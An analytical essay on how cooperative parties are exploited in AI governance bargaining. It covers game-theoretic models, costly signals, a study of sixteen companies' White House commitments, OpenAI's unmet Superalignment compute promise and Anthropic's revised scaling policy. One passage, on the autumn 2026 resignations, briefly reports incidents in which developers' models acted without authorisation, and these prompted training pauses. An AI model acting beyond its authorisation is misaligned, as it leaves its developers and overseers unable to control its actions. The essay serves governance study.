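# How Honest Parties Are Exploited in AI Governance Negotiations, and How They Can Protect Themselves

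## How honest parties get exploited in negotiations over AI

In negotiations over artificial intelligence (AI), people and organisations settle how companies build, test, sell and restrict advanced AI systems. A researcher bargains over the terms of a job, a testing organisation over access to an unreleased model, a foundation over what its grant will pay for, and a defence ministry over what soldiers may do with software. Few of these negotiations resemble a treaty conference. One side is often richer and far better informed than the other. The weaker side may have little to offer except its skill, candour and good name, which the stronger side can easily take without giving anything in return.

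The central parties are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and a few other developers of frontier models, the most capable AI systems of their day. They want talent, computing power, customers, the freedom to train the next model, and investors. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reported that in September 2026 Anthropic was preparing a share offering at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, and OpenAI one that reportedly targeted more than $1 trillion. States want security and an advantage over other states. *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Axios, 2026) quoted US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that month, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

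Employees want pay and interesting work, and many also want a say over risk. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of several rival developers signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Outside evaluators, which are independent organisations that test a developer's models or investigate its incidents, want access, time and the right to publish. Funders want their money to lower the risk. Advocates want laws or a halt to AI development. Evaluators, funders and advocates usually need a company or a government to grant them what they want.

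### What counts as exploitation

A cooperative actor tells the truth, shares information and keeps its promises even when nobody forces it to. A strategic actor shares information and makes or keeps promises only when doing so serves its own aims. Both terms describe conduct in a particular dealing, so one organisation can be cooperative with one partner and strategic with another. A party exploits another when it gains from the other's good faith but withholds what the other was to receive in return.

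Philosophers usually define exploitation more broadly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) defines it as taking unfair advantage of someone, and this includes mutually beneficial exploitation, in which both sides gain but the terms are unfair. An evaluator that accepts a few days of poor access because the alternative is none could therefore have a real complaint. But using another's weakness is not always wrong, as when a chess player attacks a gap in the opponent's defence.

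John Locke held that a seller should charge no more than the market price. A merchant may charge more for corn in a port close to famine than in a well-supplied one, because that is the going rate there, but he may not charge the captain of a ship in distress 5,000 pounds for an anchor that normally sells for 100. Locke's test works badly for AI, because access to an unreleased model has one seller and no going rate. A test of good faith is easier to apply, because it only requires checking what the weaker party gave, what the stronger party led it to expect, and whether it received that.

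Hard bargaining passes that test. If a company offers an evaluator four days with no access to the model's internals, take it or leave it, the deal may be bad for the public, but the evaluator knows the terms and can refuse.

People can also disagree honestly about risk. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explained in late 2025 why he was moving from a large funder of AI safety work to an AI developer. He described himself as substantially more worried than the typical Anthropic employee about misalignment, meaning AI systems pursuing goals their makers did not intend. Managers who sincerely rate a risk lower than their critics do, and act on that view, have not deceived anyone, although they may be wrong and cause enormous harm.

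Promises abandoned when circumstances change are harder to classify. Carlsmith found some evidence that early investors in Anthropic believed the company had committed to not pushing the frontier of AI capabilities, and Anthropic later did push it. He also noted that the company had earlier held back against its own interests, and inferred that its reluctance had been genuine, if "defeasible". He argued that profiting from a sincere reluctance that later gives way is different from breaking a promise. Carlsmith was about to join Anthropic when he wrote this, but the distinction is sound. Still, the investor loses the same thing in either case, and a strategic actor can plead changed circumstances whenever a promise becomes burdensome. By September 2026 Anthropic had also removed a pledge to halt development if it could not control its models' risks, according to The Straits Times' *‘They’re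 playing with our lives’* (2026). The removal alone does not show whether the company meant the pledge when it made it.

### The one-shot prisoner's dilemma

The prisoner's dilemma is a simple game theory model of why good faith is risky. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher studied it at the RAND Corporation in 1950. Two players each choose once, without a binding agreement, whether to cooperate or defect. In a negotiation over AI, cooperating could mean sharing what one knows and doing what one agreed to do, and defecting could mean taking the other side's contribution and giving nothing back. The table gives one player's payoff for each combination of choices.

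| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Player defects | 5 | 1 |

If the other player cooperates, a player gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the other player defects, a player gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is better either way, so two players who reason like this both defect and get 1 each, when they could have got 3 each by cooperating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) explains that the argument needs only the order of the four payoffs, with temptation (5) above reward (3), reward above punishment (1), and punishment above the "sucker" payoff (0).

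A safety researcher or funder deals with many counterparts and often cannot tell in advance which ones will cooperate. Suppose a player meets partners at random from a large population in which a share q cooperates and the rest defect. A cooperator gets 3 from each cooperating partner and 0 from each defecting one, an average of 3q. A defector gets 5 from each cooperating partner and 1 from each defecting one, an average of 5q + 1(1 − q) = 1 + 4q.

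| Share of cooperators (q) | Cooperator's average | Defector's average | Average over everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 2.00 | 1.69 |
| 0.50 | 1.50 | 3.00 | 2.25 |
| 0.75 | 2.25 | 4.00 | 2.69 |
| 1 | 3.00 | – | 3.00 |

The defector's lead is (1 + 4q) − 3q = 1 + q, which is always positive, so a party that cooperates with everyone always does worse than one that cooperates with nobody. The lead also grows as the population becomes more honest. Once more than half cooperate, a defector earns more than the 3 that everyone would get if all were honest. A strategic actor therefore does especially well in a professional community with strong habits of openness, even though every additional cooperator raises the community's average payoff.

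The calculation changes if parties can walk away. The encyclopedia describes an "optional" version in which either player can decline to deal, and both then receive a payoff between punishment and reward. Negotiators call what a party gets without a deal its fallback. If the fallback is worth 2 and q is the honest share of those willing to deal, an honest party gains from dealing only when 3q exceeds 2, which requires q to be more than two thirds. A defector gains when 1 + 4q exceeds 2, which requires only that q be more than a quarter. When q is between a quarter and two thirds, honest parties do better to stay away while dishonest ones still gain from dealing, and each honest party that leaves lowers q further.

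Real dealings are rarely this bleak, partly because people meet again, build reputations and choose their partners. *Heterogeneous Aspirations Promote Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma Game* lists such features among the reasons why universal defection often doesn't occur in practice. The one-shot game fits best where a party can make its move only once, such as when an evaluator hands over a testing method that it cannot take back.

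Journalists have applied the same model to the developers, as in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The July 2026 staff statement, quoted in the blogger thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, likewise described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" on each company and each country. Bessent's remark does not fit the model exactly, because it covers only the column of the table in which the rival races ahead. It leaves open whether the United States would also race if China stopped, as a true prisoner's dilemma requires.

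### Four routes to exploitation

The matrix shows that parties benefit from defecting, but not how they defect. In negotiations over AI, they commonly do so in four ways, often in combination.

The simplest way to exploit an honest party is to withhold information from it. Suppose a developer invites an evaluator to test whether a model can help an amateur make a dangerous virus. The developer's staff have already found that the model does far better when connected to certain software tools, but they don't tell the evaluator. The evaluator tests the model without the tools and honestly reports low scores, which the developer publishes. The report is true but misleading, and it is useful to the developer because readers trust the evaluator's honesty.

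Cheap talk is a statement that a party can make without giving anything up, so dishonest parties can make it as easily as honest ones. Imagine a foundation that asks two young companies whether they would stop training a model that proved dangerous. Both say yes, but only one means it, and the other is saying what the foundation wants to hear. Their answers don't help the foundation tell them apart, and if it awards funding based on those answers, it rewards both equally. It would learn more from a costly signal, which is an act that a party in bad faith would lose too much by copying, such as giving an outsider the legal power to stop the training.

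In a hold-up, one side waits until the other has made an investment it cannot take back and then demands better terms. Suppose a small non-profit spends a year and most of its money on test software that works only with one developer's systems. When the work is done, the developer asks for the right to remove information from the non-profit's reports before publication. The non-profit would have gone elsewhere if the developer had asked at the start, but refusing now would waste its investment, so it agrees.

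Better drafting can make a hold-up less likely but cannot rule it out, because nearly every agreement is an incomplete contract, meaning that it does not cover every situation that may arise. Suppose a clause promises an evaluator access to "each major model before release", and two years later the developer trains a model that it uses only inside the company. The clause does not specify whether internal use counts as release, so the outcome depends on who holds the control rights, the power to decide whatever the contract leaves open. If a cooperative actor negotiates hard over the wording but leaves control rights to the other side, it is protected only against the events it foresaw.

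A company's published safety policy shows the problem especially clearly, because the company usually writes the policy and controls how it is amended. Carlsmith made this point about Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safety measures to the capabilities of the company's models. He wrote that even a revision that follows the policy's own amendment procedure shows the limits of relying on voluntary commitments, which no court or regulator can enforce as such.

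Departing employees can face something close to a hold-up. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) reports that until May 2024, OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing staff to sign agreements that barred them from criticising the company or revealing that the agreements existed. OpenAI stopped after a public outcry. According to Carlsmith, Anthropic also once had secret non-disparagement agreements, but has since discontinued them and stopped enforcing the old ones.

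Borrowing an honest party's credibility is the form of exploitation most specific to this field. A developer might appoint a respected professor to a safety board, put her photograph on its website and cite the board when legislators ask about regulation, but never show the board a model before launch. She would be lending the developer her reputation in return for influence she never gets. This is usually called safety-washing, which means using safety work or safety researchers to look more responsible than one's conduct warrants. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026) describes the related practice of ethics-washing, in which ethics serves as a reputational asset rather than a binding constraint, while product plans and release dates drive the actual decisions.

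Technical results can serve the same purpose. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) use the word more narrowly, to mean presenting improvements in general capability as advances in safety. To see how easily this could happen, they took the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen or so standard tests of knowledge and reasoning and extracted the single factor that best explained the differences between models. They used each model's score on this factor, which accounted for about 71% of the variation, as its capability score. They then checked how closely the models' capability ranking matched their rankings on various safety benchmarks.

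Scores on MT-Bench, a test of conversation that researchers use to measure alignment with human preferences, had a 78.7% correlation with capability. For Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote for the better of two answers, the correlation was 62.1%. Tests presented as measures of capability correlate with one another at 67.5% on average, so these two "alignment" scores tracked capability about as closely as one capability test tracks another. A developer could therefore raise them by training a larger model and announce progress on safety. The study does not show that any particular company has done this, and a researcher could sincerely misread such a score.

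People who lend their credibility to a claim share the risk if it proves inflated. *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy* (2026) draws on earlier work on greenwashing, the environmental counterpart of AI washing, to conclude that inflated claims may win temporary legitimacy but erode trust once exposed. A professor whose name appeared beside such a claim can expect to lose some trust as well.

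### Do safety researchers lend AI companies their good name?

Critics of the large developers think these companies borrow credibility from the whole profession of safety research. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, advises readers never to take a job at a frontier company, even in safety. It argues that most safety work there "enables or excuses continued scaling", meaning the training of ever larger models, and doesn't address the hard problems. Safety work enables scaling because its techniques often improve the product. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, began as a way to make models behave and became a breakthrough in making chatbots marketable. Safety work excuses scaling because a visible safety team makes a company appear to have the risks under control.

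The researchers also contribute their talent. Some applicants reason that the company would otherwise hire somebody less careful, so their joining changes little. 80,000 Hours, a careers adviser that recommends some of these jobs, finds this argument weak because the company presumably expected better work from the applicant than from the next candidate, and high salaries suggest that good people are scarce.

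The reply is that some work can be done only inside an AI company. 80,000 Hours points out that employees may have stronger models, more computing power, more information and better collaborators than outsiders, and that those who design safety procedures can talk to the people who will have to follow them. Good practice can also spread between companies. Anthropic's 2023 scaling policy seems to have prompted OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write similar ones within a year. Carlsmith adds that an AI developer is unusually well placed to share evidence of danger and support regulation, so even people who mainly want AI development to slow down may find useful work at one.

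The forum essay responds to several of these claims. Companies reserve their most sensitive information for senior staff, so a new recruit who plans to blow the whistle may never see the evidence. Whistleblowers generally get only one chance, because the company will then keep them away from sensitive research, and this tempts people to wait too long. To steer a company, a newcomer would have to gain influence without adopting the company's outlook, push against its financial interests and survive the backlash. The author thinks people have already tried this, "and the incentives won".

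Carlsmith concedes that his joining Anthropic could signal more approval of the company than he feels, and that it adds to a concentration of safety talent in one company, which he regards as a real problem. To try to limit the damage in advance, he published his disagreements, including his view that the technology has a double-digit chance of destroying humanity's future. He also secured a control right, in contract terms, before his first day, while he could still turn the job down. He would need Anthropic's approval only for what he wrote about his work there, and could publish on everything else in his own name.

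Events in the autumn of 2026 partly supported each side. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that neither it nor OpenAI, his previous employer, was acting responsibly. Nolan reported that two senior colleagues who stayed, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, publicly backed parts of his account. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans above 10% within a decade and said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. So insiders could still speak out, and their position made the warning hard to dismiss. It is less clear whether the warning changed what the companies did. Both had taken steps to pause training while they investigated incidents in which their models acted without authorisation, yet on August 28 OpenAI had begun training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one.

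A month later David Robinson, who had led the safety reports for 12 launches, left OpenAI. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), he wrote that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and that rushing from one launch to the next left too little room for care. OpenAI answered that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (Simon, 2026) introduces an interview in which he called the company's culture "broken". This complaint is not an accusation that the reports misled anyone. Still, such reports help the public to trust a launch, and the person in charge of them had come to think the launches were too hurried.

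Much of the dispute is about whether inside influence survives when it becomes expensive for the company. Carlsmith himself is wary of any plan that relies on Anthropic doing the right thing at crippling commercial cost. Timing also favours the company, because a well-known researcher lends it credibility on the day it announces the appointment but gains influence later, if at all, and largely at the company's discretion. This is a hold-up problem even when everyone means well, but it becomes exploitation only if the company then withholds the influence.

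### When the company is the exposed party

A developer with far more power than an evaluator may have far less than a government. Anthropic refused to let the US military use its technology for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon then designated the company a "supply chain risk". Meanwhile, OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating to accept the arrangement Anthropic had rejected, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. Nearly a thousand employees of the two companies signed a letter, under the slogan "We Will Not Be Divided", urging their employers to resist the pressure.

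Anthropic was the lone cooperator in the table, if one accepts its view that the limits served everyone. It bore the consequences of refusing, and a rival could take the contract. The military argues that a supplier should not decide what a state's armed forces may do, and a buyer who walks away over unacceptable terms is only bargaining hard. The designation went further, since it marked the company as a danger to other buyers. *AI Safety Findings Keep Losing to Product Timelines* (Voss, 2026) reports that a federal judge ruled the designation unlawful in August 2026.

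## Judging whether the other side will keep its word

Before relying on a promise, a cooperative actor can check four things: whether the other side has kept earlier promises, whether keeping this one will still be in its interest when the time comes, who inside the organisation could overrule the person making it, and what the organisation has given up to be believed. Suppose a developer's head of safety offers an evaluator six weeks with the next model. The evaluator should find out whether earlier evaluators got the time they were promised, whether a rival's launch might shorten the six weeks, who sets the release date, and whether the company would accept a contractual penalty for giving less time.

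An evaluator that loses the six weeks it was promised is harmed just as much if the promise was sincere. Sincerity still matters, because a sincere partner is more likely to act fairly in situations the contract doesn't cover.

### Costly signals

In 1973, the economist Michael Spence used hiring to show how costly signals can distinguish people when words cannot. An employer can't see how productive applicants are, but can see how long they studied. Suppose a less able worker produces 1 unit and an abler one 2, and a year of study costs the less able worker 1 unit and the abler one half a unit. The employer pays 2 to anyone with enough study and 1 to everyone else. If the employer requires a year and a half, the abler worker will study, because it costs 0.75 and raises pay by 1, but the less able worker won't, because it would cost 1.5. The employer can then tell them apart, even if the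 abler worker learned nothing from studying.

This works because it is harder for one worker than for the other. A $10 million gift to a safety charity costs a developer the same whether or not it intends to keep its promises, so the gift shows mainly that the developer can afford to look generous. A developer that gives outsiders the right to inspect its training records risks relatively little if it follows its own rules, and a great deal if it doesn't.

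The political scientist Andrew Kydd later applied the idea to trust between states. A state that wants peace can reassure a rival by making a concession that would hurt if the rival took advantage of it. The concession must be large enough that an aggressive state wouldn't make it just to lull the other side, but small enough that a peaceful state could make it without risking defeat in a war. Kydd's main case is the end of the Cold War. In 1988 Mikhail Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by half a million troops, which a government planning to attack Western Europe would have wanted to keep.

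A listener can use Bayes' rule to work out how much a signal should change their trust in a company. Suppose 100 of 200 companies are sincere, so the listener starts with 50% trust in each. If 90% of the sincere companies and 80% of the insincere ones would sign a certain pledge, then 90 sincere and 80 insincere companies sign, and the chance that a signatory is sincere is 90 out of 170, or 53%. If 60% of the sincere companies but only 5% of the insincere ones would let outsiders inspect their training records, then 60 sincere and 5 insincere companies do so, and the chance that a company allowing inspection is sincere is 60 out of 65, or 92%.

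| | Sincere companies that do it | Insincere companies that do it | Trust in a company that does it | Trust in a company that doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign the pledge | 45 of 50 | 40 of 50 | 53% | 33% |
| Allow inspection | 30 of 50 | 2.5 of 50 | 92% | 30% |

How much a pledge or an inspection right should raise a listener's trust depends on how much more likely a sincere company is to offer it than an insincere one. The ratio is 90 to 80, or 1.125, for the pledge and 60 to 5, or 12, for the inspection right. It would take about 21 independent pledges to justify as much trust as one inspection right, and a company's pledges are rarely independent because the same people make them for the same reasons. The listener's conclusion also depends on their initial trust. A listener who starts out 20% confident that the company is sincere should be only 22% confident after the pledge, but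 75% confident after the inspection right.

The last column helps explain why companies sign pledges. When nearly everyone signs, a company that refuses to sign looks worse than one that was never asked. In the example, 40% of sincere companies also refuse inspection, perhaps to protect trade secrets, so refusing inspection doesn't prove that a company is insincere.

### Sixteen companies sign the same promises

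Something close to this experiment happened in 2023 and 2024, when the White House secured the same eight voluntary commitments from 16 companies. The companies agreed, among other things, to test models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks and protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could use to run it. The White House set up no system for checking whether they did so.

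In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats. They looked for the answers in what each company had published up to the end of 2024. Two of the researchers separately answered every question for all 16 companies. They agreed on 76% of the 480 answers and settled the rest with their co-authors.

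The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple came last with 13%. All 16 companies had signed, so an outsider could not have used the signature to predict which ones would later show evidence of compliance. They did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17%, eleven scored zero and none got full marks.

A zero doesn't prove that a company broke its promise. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and companies have good reasons to keep some security arrangements secret. But for each of the three questions on the security of model weights, at least one company had published enough to pass, and Wang and colleagues conclude that others could probably disclose more without weakening their defences. High scores can also mislead. The average for marking AI-generated sound and images was 92%, partly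 because companies that made no such models passed automatically.

The answers also suggest that incentives matter. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps promote the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had an arrangement to share non-public information with the government, and only Google and Inflection showed that they had given their trust and safety teams real authority or resources. The study can't show whether the pledge caused any of this, because companies might have done the same without it. A negotiator should therefore give little credit for promises that were easy to keep, and look for ones the company kept even when it lost money or time by doing so.

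The July 2023 version of the White House commitments covered only models more powerful than any yet released, so a company behind the leaders could sign it and have no obligations until it built a more powerful model than theirs. By September, the White House had changed the wording to cover models more powerful than the company's own best.

### OpenAI's 20% of compute

OpenAI scored highest in that study, but it had also made a much more specific promise outside the White House commitments. In July 2023 it set up a team called Superalignment to find ways of controlling AI systems smarter than people. It promised to devote "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to this work (compute is the processing power of specialised chips). Less than a year later, the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI disbanded the team.

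Kahn (2024) reports in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that six people familiar with the team's work said it never received anything close to 20%. It got a much smaller share of the ordinary compute budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra chips between budgets, but the company's leaders routinely turned them down. The sources said Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and others, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, took part in the decisions.

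The sources were anonymous, and some feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company. But Leike supported part of their account under his own name, writing that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". The sources disagreed about when the shortage began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever, then a board member, voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. That would make the shortage partly a result of conflict within the company. Another said the team had lacked compute from the start, which would be harder to excuse.

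OpenAI, McGrew and Murati did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied publicly to Leike's criticism. They thanked him, said that safety work had to keep pace with each new model, and put more weight on testing models under development than on theories about future ones. They may have sincerely changed their view about which research works best, but that does not explain why the company did not withdraw its promise when it refused to provide the chips.

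The promise was also badly worded. One source said that nobody told the team how to calculate the 20%. It might have meant 20% in each of four years, 5% a year, or most of it in the fourth year. On that last reading, OpenAI could have given the team very little compute for three years without technically breaking its word. The promise also covered only chips secured by July 2023, so the promised amount would have become a smaller share of the company's total compute as OpenAI bought more chips.

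A researcher thinking of joining the team in 2023 could have spotted much of this by asking who controlled the chips. The team's leader, Sutskever, was a co-founder and board member, which looked like strong protection. But other executives controlled the budget for the chips, and the sources said that after he lost power, nobody on the team had enough influence to argue for its share. OpenAI could have made the promise a costly signal by reserving a stated number of chips for the team each quarter and letting the team, rather than the groups competing for those chips, decide how to use them.

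### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy began in September 2023 as a set of if-then rules. If a model became able to help people make biological weapons, for example, the company would need stricter safeguards, which it grouped into numbered AI Safety Levels. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, explains that Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time.

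An exception in a footnote to Anthropic's policy at first covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version of the policy, in October 2024, widened the exception to let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of the danger thresholds without equivalent protection.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on February 24, separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic will keep its existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. The stronger protections that it thinks more dangerous models will need are now mostly recommendations for the industry, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It also publishes safety goals, which it describes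 as "not hard commitments", and issues a report on its models' risks every three to six months.

Anthropic still promises to delay its most capable models in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all the competitors with such models can make that argument, it will wait until it can too. It makes no similar promise for the case that worries it most, in which rivals race ahead without adequate protection. In terms of the prisoner's dilemma, Anthropic used to say it would cooperate, with an exception, and now says it will cooperate if the others do or if it is far enough ahead. It will judge for itself which situation it is in, and it admits that it will often lack the information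 to be sure.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. Its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, so reaching one did not persuade other companies or governments to act. The American political climate had turned against regulation. And one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. Anthropic gave the example of security good enough to stop the most capable state hackers, which the research organisation RAND had described as "currently not possible". Anthropic said it could have defined the higher safety levels loosely enough to meet them easily, but that this would have defeated their purpose.

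Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, made the argument about competition more bluntly in a TIME interview quoted by Futurism, saying that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models". In the policy, Anthropic argues that if a careful developer paused while others went on, the least careful ones would set the pace. It adds that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise before having to either keep or break it.

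Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) that Anthropic had always been able to change the policy and had warned that it might do so if rivals did not adopt similar commitments. He acknowledged that people could easily have got the impression that the company was "binding ourselves to the mast". Some got it from Anthropic's own staff. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled that, in almost every conversation on the subject, employees had described the policy as an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, points out that Karnofsky was not at Anthropic when it made the commitments, so he was revising promises that other people had asked the public to rely on.

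Williams and Freund were unhappy at first about Anthropic's revision of its policy, but became more positive as they studied it. They already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they saw that the old policy gave it a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could trigger expensive safeguards or a halt. They thought openly dropping the promise to pause was better than keeping it and then using the exception. Still, they thought the promise had some force, because breaking it would have attracted public scrutiny and perhaps regulators. They also note that Anthropic still sets its own goals and grades its own progress.

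### Changed facts or bad faith?

A party that abandons a promise will usually say that circumstances have changed. The other side can test this explanation by comparing it with what the party knew when it made the promise. Anthropic says it recognised in 2023 that some of the later safeguards would probably be difficult or impossible for one company to achieve alone, and hoped that governments would be helping by then. The difficulty was therefore already known in 2026, but the hope of government help had faded. That change was real but foreseeable, and the company could have stated in the main text of the original policy that its promise depended on government help.

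It also matters when the party announces the change, and to whom. Anthropic published its new terms and its reasons before it reached the higher safety levels, so employees, customers and critics could respond. OpenAI didn't announce any change to its 20% promise. The team learned of the change as its requests were refused, and the public found out only after the team had been disbanded.

A sincere party will also have put effort or resources into keeping the promise before giving it up. Anthropic built the safeguards that its policy required for the third safety level, switched them on in May 2025 and kept them under the new version of the policy. It had been less reliable about defining the next level in advance. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accused the company of retreating from a 2023 promise to do so. Anthropic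 later said it had deliberately left the higher levels largely undefined until it understood the models better.

A party whose revisions always loosen its own obligations deserves less trust than one whose revisions sometimes add to them. By July 8, 2026, Anthropic had amended the policy four more times. Anthropic (2026) reports that one of these amendments let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, request outside reviews of the risk reports and approve the reviewers. This reduced management's control over who checks its work.

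Bayes' rule can combine these judgements. Suppose that 60% of sincere companies in Anthropic's position would have made the February revision, and 90% of insincere ones. An observer who had thought Anthropic 50% likely to be sincere should then lower that estimate to 40%. Suppose also that 10% of sincere companies would have promised a team chips and then quietly refused them, against 60% of insincere ones. That evidence alone should lower the estimate from 50% to 14%. Other observers will choose different figures, but anyone who thinks the two cases are equally damning has to explain why a sincere company would be as likely to do one as the other.

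Even an observer who is certain that Anthropic meant its original promise should expect less of its future ones, because the company has now said it does not consider itself bound to pause alone while competitors advance. A partner who needs a promise to hold in that situation should not rely on Anthropic's good intentions.

### Did charity blind the safety community?

Richard Ngo, who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, thinks AI safety researchers have been far too trusting. In *What just happened?* (Ngo, 2026), he argues that the community treated bad conduct as honest error because it was afraid to criticise powerful people in public and had strong norms of charity. As a result, it could not openly establish who was fooling themselves and who was lying. Ngo includes himself in this criticism, recalling that he voted down a post that criticised the community's silence about AI companies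 because he feared it would alienate OpenAI.

His explanation is that people defended work that sped up AI development by comparing it with what would have happened otherwise. They argued that somebody else would have done it, or that faster progress now would prevent a more dangerous leap later. Such arguments are hard to check because nobody can observe the alternative, so people can nearly always find one that supports what they already want to do.

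One of Ngo's examples is Altman, who argued around 2022 or 2023 that faster progress on algorithms would reduce a "compute overhang", a surplus of chips that a later breakthrough could put to use, making AI much more powerful almost overnight. Ngo accepted the argument, then learned that Altman was planning to raise enormous sums for chip factories, which would add to the surplus. He concluded that Altman had been lying about his motives. Altman may instead have changed his mind, and the plans alone don't show which explanation is right. But they conflicted with Altman's stated reason, which Ngo says he had "flinched away" from doubting.

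Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, replied to Ngo's post. He agreed that he should change course if researchers who had reasoned as he does had made things worse. But he did not think Ngo had shown this, because Ngo had counted the harm of their work much more carefully than the benefit. Marks also defended his habit of not denouncing groups in public. He wants readers to be able to take his words at face value, without wondering whether they are moves in a power struggle. Another commenter thought that people with very different assumptions about AI would disagree this deeply even if nobody was fooling themselves.

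Marks said that Anthropic's leaders had generally been reasonable and open to good arguments when safety staff made requests. He added that if they had tricked him into believing this, they would probably trick other people too. An honest insider's good opinion is useful evidence, but it can mislead because a skilled deceiver would also try to win it.

Ngo prefers evidence of integrity that involves a sacrifice or risk, such as giving up money, status or power, or criticising a powerful person when few others will. He doesn't think generosity in other areas, such as large donations to charity, shows that a person will be honest. Jan Kulveit, a researcher in Prague, replied that the community rarely rewards such sacrifices because it rarely sees them. His own group kept quiet about ideas that could have sped up AI, and then had trouble raising money and keeping staff. The researchers people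 praise for leaving AI companies on principle had first gained attention by joining them. In Spence's terms, even a large sacrifice is not a signal if nobody can see it.

The discussion also showed how suspicion can be mistaken. Ngo had written that Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, was unwilling to hold back even an influential paper on how AI improves with scale. Commenters replied that the paper had gone unpublished for about six months, and one had heard that Amodei opposed publishing it. Ngo admitted that he had inferred this attitude from Amodei's role as the paper's senior author, and withdrew the claim.

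In the comments he went further and proposed that the community should by default treat arguments about unobservable alternatives as rationalisations, unless the speaker has already shown a lot of integrity. This would catch some dishonest people but also many honest ones, because almost any decision about AI policy depends on guessing what would happen otherwise. A better idea in the same post is to ask people to state in advance which beliefs their decision depends on, and to say so publicly if those beliefs change. Others can then compare the written statement with later conduct, without having to guess at motives. Ngo argues that if Amodei had publicly discussed his intention that Anthropic should not advance AI capabilities, outsiders and employees could have responded properly when the company began to do so.

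Cynics should write down their predictions too. After the February revision of Anthropic's policy, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of AI developers, wrote that he had never put the "faintest, tiniest credence" in the policy and invited others to notice how often his cynicism proved right. One reader in the discussion of *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* was willing to give him credit but asked where he had called the policy empty beforehand.

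### Warning signs and the cost of distrust

The clearest warning sign is a promise that nobody could show to be broken, because it has no deadline, no unit of measurement or no agreed starting point. Another is the refusal of a check that would be little trouble to the promiser, especially one that a competitor already allows. A third is a promise that depends on money, staff or chips controlled by someone else who has promised nothing. If a company lets outsiders go on believing that it made a stronger commitment than it did, it is already benefiting from their mistake, whether or not it meant to mislead them.

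None of these signs proves bad faith, and acting on them has drawbacks. For the 100 companies in the earlier example, we assume that sincere ones cooperate and insincere ones defect. As in the earlier prisoner's dilemma, an honest party gets 3 from a company that cooperates, 0 from one that defects, and 2 if it walks away. The table shows the honest party's average result under five rules.

| The honest party deals with | Average result |
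|---|---|
| Every company | 1.50 |
| Companies that sign the pledge | 1.65 |
| No company | 2.00 |
| Companies that allow inspection | 2.25 |
| Exactly the 50 sincere companies | 2.50 |

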